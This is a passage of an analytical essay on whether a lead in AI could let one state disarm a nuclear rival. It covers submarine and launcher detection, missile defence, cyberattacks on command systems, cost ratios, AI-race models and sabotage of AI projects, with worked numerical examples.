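| Each of three submarines, with 100 warheads aboard, has a 1% chance of escaping | 3 | 97% | 100 warheads |
| Each warhead has a separate 0.1% chance of escaping | 0.3 | 74% | One or two warheads |
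| The same, with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that spares half the force | 8 | 70% | 150 warheads |

Grouping warheads on a few submarines makes an attack on them more likely to succeed completely, but far worse for the attacker if it fails. A follower should worry about the second row, because the attack there carries a risk of only 3 per cent. By the earlier formula for resolve, a government that valued the prize at 100 and its own destruction at 1,000 would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent. But the leader would have to know that the risk was 3 per cent and not 30, which is much harder if the follower has several kinds of weapon.

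### Finding submarines

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. The sources Winter-Levy lists on 80,000 Hours include sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale adds satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which might reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But satellites would reveal submarines only from time to time, so Pimpale thinks underwater drones would have to track them in between.

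The drones would struggle to report what they found. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and sound carries little information and may reveal the sender. Bruce Jones and David Victor's *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, 2026) concludes that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, Jones and Victor argue that these limits sharply restrict AI-driven "kill webs", networks of devices that find and attack targets. They expect stealth to matter more than connectivity under water.

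American work on large underwater drones shows little sign of a sudden breakthrough. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca is about five years late and that another design, Manta Ray, is about a decade from operational use. Jones told O'Connor that Washington had repeatedly started and stopped such projects, partly because of the communication problem.

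Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only combination that improved detection was AI with passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out sound. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The US Navy is already pursuing that gain, and tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

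Better software cannot avoid a trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, which *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) treats as a fundamental limit. Suppose an attacker divides the follower's patrol areas into 100,000 patches of sea, ten of which contain a submarine. A system that raises a false alarm over only 0.1 per cent of the empty patches will report about 100 submarines that are not there. A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines. Repeated searches would remove random errors, but not decoys designed to look real every time.

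The follower can also use AI and new sensors to protect its submarines. Stefanick points out that a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than near a distant enemy's. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby waters, where their aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten the forces hunting them. The United States also had just 50 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

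This conclusion is more certain for the United States than for China. American submarines are quieter and can disappear into open ocean, so an enemy can rarely start trailing them. Chinese submarines have to leave ports close to American allies. Brookes (2026), an American rear admiral, told a US congressional commission that Chinese military academics worry about American surveillance detecting submarines as they leave port, and that this concern is driving investment in quieter boats and seabed systems. An American AI lead would therefore threaten China's submarines long before an equal Chinese lead threatened America's.

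Some experts are much less confident in submarines. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, writes that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". The studies by Sanchez and Stefanick are better evidence about known detection methods because they compare particular technologies with physical limits. But they cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of, and advanced AI might discover one.

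### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers may be more exposed than submarines because satellites can observe them on land. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers already have pictures they can use to train software to recognise them. Pimpale expects a large constellation of radar satellites to watch the ground almost continuously, even at night and through cloud.

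Published studies usually assume that an attacker would bombard the whole area a launcher might have reached. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker last saw it 30 minutes before the warheads arrive, and each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that sighting, so the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover the area. Against 100 launchers it would need 1,600, nearly as many warheads as the United States has deployed. If AI let the attacker follow each launcher until 10 minutes before impact, the area would shrink to a ninth, and the minimum would fall to two warheads per launcher, or 200 for all 100.

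The defender can reverse much of this gain cheaply. If it builds four convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker has 500 targets and again needs at least 1,000 warheads. Lalwani also suggested covering roads with netting, and in a crisis the defender could attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage. Faster trucks help too, because the search area grows with the square of their speed. If a truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, the attacker would need at least 36 warheads to cover everywhere it could have gone in the 30 minutes since it was sighted.

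The follower can take all of these measures without matching the leader's AI, but it has to know what the leader's sensors can detect. A net that hides a truck from a camera may not hide it from radar, and a decoy that stands still while real launchers move will not fool the leader for long.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them in less than half an hour. AI could help it predict their paths, choose targets faster and distinguish warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But Winter-Levy warned on 80,000 Hours that the software would need reliable data on enemy decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. They could also change how their missiles behave in tests to give the software misleading examples.

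The most ambitious American project is Golden Dome, a planned missile defence that includes interceptors in space. President Trump ordered work on it in 2025. Pimpale compares such a system to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States abandoned because of its cost. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, ready to stop any missiles that survived a first strike and were launched in retaliation.

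Space-based interceptors could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But that phase lasts only a few minutes, and satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most of the interceptors would be too far away at any given moment. If one in 1,000 were close enough to reach a missile in time, a system of 20,000 interceptors could stop at most 20 missiles launched together from one region. AI might make each interceptor cheaper or more accurate, but most would still be too far away when the missiles were launched.

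The follower can exploit this by launching many missiles at once. It can also send them from unexpected directions, use manoeuvrable gliders, or attack the defence. Soviet engineers found in the 1980s that such measures could cost far less than the defence they were meant to defeat. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

The greater worry, as with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, is a defence that only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Twenty interceptors would make little difference against 300 missiles but might stop all of the 15 that were left. Golden Dome can therefore frighten Chinese planners even if they are confident it could never stop a full attack.

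### Disrupting command and control

A rival with an AI lead might leave the weapons intact but keep anyone from ordering their use. American nuclear command and control relies on more than 150 separate systems, including satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command centres and communication links. AI could make mobile command posts easier to track and help anti-satellite weapons find their targets. AI would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit.

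Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible threat and the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system, but thinks AI of the kind Anthropic demonstrated with its Mythos model could find flaws that would let the attacker confuse or delay it. Even a short delay could help an attacker that was also hunting submarines and launchers. A cyberattack could also disable many weapons at once, which would endanger a small arsenal more than losing a few missiles would.

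Governments guard against this with separate networks that run on different software and frequencies, and with some equipment that is not digital. They can also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. The attacker would probably have to stay inside the networks for a long time, and if the intrusion were discovered, it might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could rehearse only on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a highly secret system.

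Retaliation may not need a working command system. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has Perimetr, a system designed to transmit launch orders if a nuclear strike destroys the leadership. An attacker therefore could not assume that cutting off orders from the capital would prevent retaliation.

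A hidden cyberattack is dangerous even if it fails to disarm anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

### Whether AI could reverse the cost of defence

Most of these countermeasures work because hiding or adding a weapon costs less than finding or stopping it. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other adds, divided by the price of that weapon. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 to 1.

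Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could reverse this ratio. To carry out a disarming strike, the leader would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been expense rather than physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If the follower's costs stayed the same, the leader could build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than the follower could add missiles.

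The argument depends on how much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from intellectual work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, because it requires extra paperwork and workers with security clearances earn high wages.

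These figures support a large saving but not necessarily a tenfold one. The two companies spend the remaining 31 to 51 per cent of their money on producing what they sell, so if AI eliminated all their other costs, total spending would fall only to between a third and a half of what it was. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. That may be possible, since production includes engineering work and overpriced components, but it is a much stronger claim than that AI can replace most office work.

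In the interceptor example, the price would have to fall even further to favour the defender. At a tenth of its original price, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Pimpale gets a ratio that favours the defender by supposing that the price falls to a hundredth of the original, or $100,000. In space, the defender would also need many interceptors for each one within range. If it needed 1,000 in orbit to stop one more missile from the same region, they would cost $100 million even at $100,000 each.

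The follower's costs will probably fall too. If its AI is nine months behind, it can expect similar savings in design work about nine months after the leader, though it may have fewer chips to exploit them. The leader would need years to launch its satellites and build its interceptors. The cost argument is therefore most convincing if the leader's advantage keeps growing, or if the follower lacks the factories to turn better designs into weapons.

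### Progress against adaptation

Winter-Levy proposed on 80,000 Hours that the follower's vulnerability depends on whether AI progress gives the leader a usable advantage faster than the follower adapts. The follower could adapt too slowly because AI improves very suddenly or because its bureaucracy is slow.

The follower is much safer if it can see the threat coming. Suppose the leader needs six years to build a new satellite network, and the follower notices after one year and needs three more to respond. The follower finishes two years before the network is ready. But if the breakthrough is software that interprets existing satellite images better, the leader might need only one year, and the follower would have nothing to photograph. If the follower noticed after two years and again took three to respond, it would be vulnerable for four years and unaware of it for the first.

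A rapid acceleration in research would shorten all these times. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, the submarines that Stefanick expects to stay safe for 20 years would stay safe for only two. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligent attackers.

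Neither forecast is conclusive, but the follower has the easier task because it only has to leave the leader in doubt. Nets, decoys and extra trucks take months to make, while submarines and new communication systems take many years. A follower that prepares simple measures early is therefore much safer than one that waits for proof of a breakthrough.

### Would the leader dare to strike?

The leader could test parts of a disarming strike, such as following one submarine on an exercise, but it could not rehearse attacking all the submarines, all the launchers and the command system at once. Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on it.

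Armed forces would also need time to adopt the technology, change their plans and practise. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Lalwani and Winter-Levy cite, argues that AI could help the defender deceive an attacker, and that some of the search problems may be too complex for even very advanced AI. Winter-Levy is less sure of the second claim. A government that had seen its AI succeed at many other difficult tasks might trust it more than these arguments suggest, even when it was wrong.

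Political restraint might also hold the leader back, as it helped restrain the United States during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. Winter-Levy said American leaders expected public disapproval and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The monopoly also did not make Soviet leaders consistently cautious. In June 1948 they blocked the land routes to West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in supplies.

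The United States was cautious partly because its arsenal was small, about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and partly because the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response to an attack. An AI leader able to disarm its rival completely might face no comparable threat. Not everyone favoured restraint, either. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

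Better weapons might also weaken moral restraint. Pimpale argues that small warheads on very accurate missiles could destroy silos with little fallout, reducing the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might find such an attack easier to contemplate. But the attack could still fail, and a follower whose command system was under attack might retaliate before it knew the warheads were small.

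If both governments believed the leader could strike, it might also be able to demand concessions just by threatening to, as in the earlier example where one side could fight with little harm to itself. The follower would then have to judge whether the leader was bluffing about a capability that neither side could test.

### When waiting offers no protection

Some models of the AI race assume that retaliation will not work. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states racing to deploy *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The first to deploy gains everything if its system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

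Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *π* the chance that AGI is safe, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. The first state to deploy expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The other gets none of the benefit but shares the danger, so it expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. Deploying first is better than being second whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. *D* drops out of the comparison because a state faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first.

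Suppose *π* is 0.8, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If safe AGI is worth 100, the first state expects −130 and the second −200. Each therefore rushes to deploy, although both would get zero if neither did. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack keeps the status quo, worth zero. Here *π* stands for the chance that a first strike succeeds, and a state considering one must weigh that gamble against safety rather than a disaster it expects anyway.

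| Decision | Prize needed if *D* is 1,000 | Prize needed if *D* is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy AGI to avoid being second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploy AGI only if the expected gain is positive | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| Launch a nuclear first strike | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The last two rows are identical because the calculation is the same in both. A first strike becomes less attractive as nuclear war becomes more destructive, but the prospect of a worse AI catastrophe doesn't slow a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway.

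The result depends on how bad it is to come second. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely, unrestrained by any credible threat of retaliation. If the second state instead received 40 per cent of the benefit, the prize needed to make racing worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. The suicide region would disappear only if that state's share reached about 49 per cent. A nuclear deterrent protects what a state already has, so it should also weaken the incentive to race, even though it does not give the state a share of its rival's AI benefits.

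Tan's model also assumes that if one state waits, its rival will not follow. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states that have not yet begun to race can both hold back if they fear a catastrophe more than they value winning. Tan's model therefore describes well two governments that believe restraint is hopeless and that coming second would mean losing everything, but it does not show that either belief is correct.

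### The follower's choices

A follower that fears for its deterrent can build more silos, launchers and submarines, as China has been doing. It can also check its command system for flaws and prepare decoys. Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would help in the short term but might become unaffordable if the leader could counter each new weapon for less than it cost to build.

The follower can also seek a treaty limiting satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power each side uses for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign, because only the follower would benefit. But a leader might prefer limits to facing a rival with more warheads and less time to decide whether to use them. The superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972 even though the United States had better technology. Inspecting AI would be harder than counting interceptors, because officials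 cannot easily see what a data centre is being used for.

The most aggressive choice is to attack the leader's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will do this, and call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which no state bids for complete dominance because each knows that doing so will provoke sabotage. The attacks could begin with spying and covert damage to a model's training, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and end with missile strikes. Moving the data centres underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

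Hendrycks and colleagues base this prediction on the claim that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." This assumes what the nuclear revolution argument disputes. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which destroys it. But a state that is behind has good reason to risk war over a strategic monopoly and much less reason to risk it over subnuclear dominance.

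Suppose a follower counts either being disarmed or fighting a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader's project and a 3 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. If the follower thinks the project has a 30 per cent chance of leading to its disarmament, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 150 and adds an expected loss of 30. If it puts that chance at 2 per cent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of only 10, which is not worth the added 30. A follower with more secure nuclear forces would put the chance of disarmament lower, so it has less reason to sabotage the project.

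The leader's nuclear deterrent also protects its data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. They accept that a government might risk war if it saw the rival's AI improving explosively. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only before sufficiently capable systems exist. If so, a follower would have to act when the evidence of danger was weakest.

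MAIM also rests on the fear of an AI accident, which is separate from the fear of falling behind. Nuclear weapons cannot prevent such an accident, so a state might try to stop a reckless project even if it was willing to come second to a careful one. Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections that would help states tell ordinary AI services from destabilising projects, which would make them less likely to sabotage a project by mistake for either reason.

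### Fear without a working weapon

A country can react to a rival's AI lead even if the rival cannot disarm it. Chinese military researchers already write about American AI finding China's missiles, although nobody has shown publicly that it can. Pimpale expects governments with such fears to expand their arsenals, rely more on launching on warning, and threaten one another's satellites and chip industries before anyone has finished building the systems.

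Many of the measures that protect a deterrent make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy gave several examples on 80,000 Hours. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash. Commanders who communicate less, to avoid interception, may miss an order to stop. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that are losing ground may also be tempted to automate the decision to launch.

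Suppose a follower adopts launch on warning because it believes the leader might soon be able to destroy its missiles on the ground. Suppose also that a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, and that the follower's government has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a real attack. The new policy then adds about 0.1 per cent a year to the risk of nuclear war, or roughly 3 per cent over 30 years. The follower will think this worthwhile if it believes the policy reduces the yearly chance of a disarming attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the leader never had the ability or the intention to attack, the policy will have put both countries at greater risk without making a disarming attack any less likely.

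The leader could reduce the danger by limiting the systems its rival fears most, but it may not know which ones those are. It may also want to exaggerate its AI capabilities to gain bargaining power. Such a bluff could succeed in one dispute but lead the rival to put its missiles on higher alert in the next.
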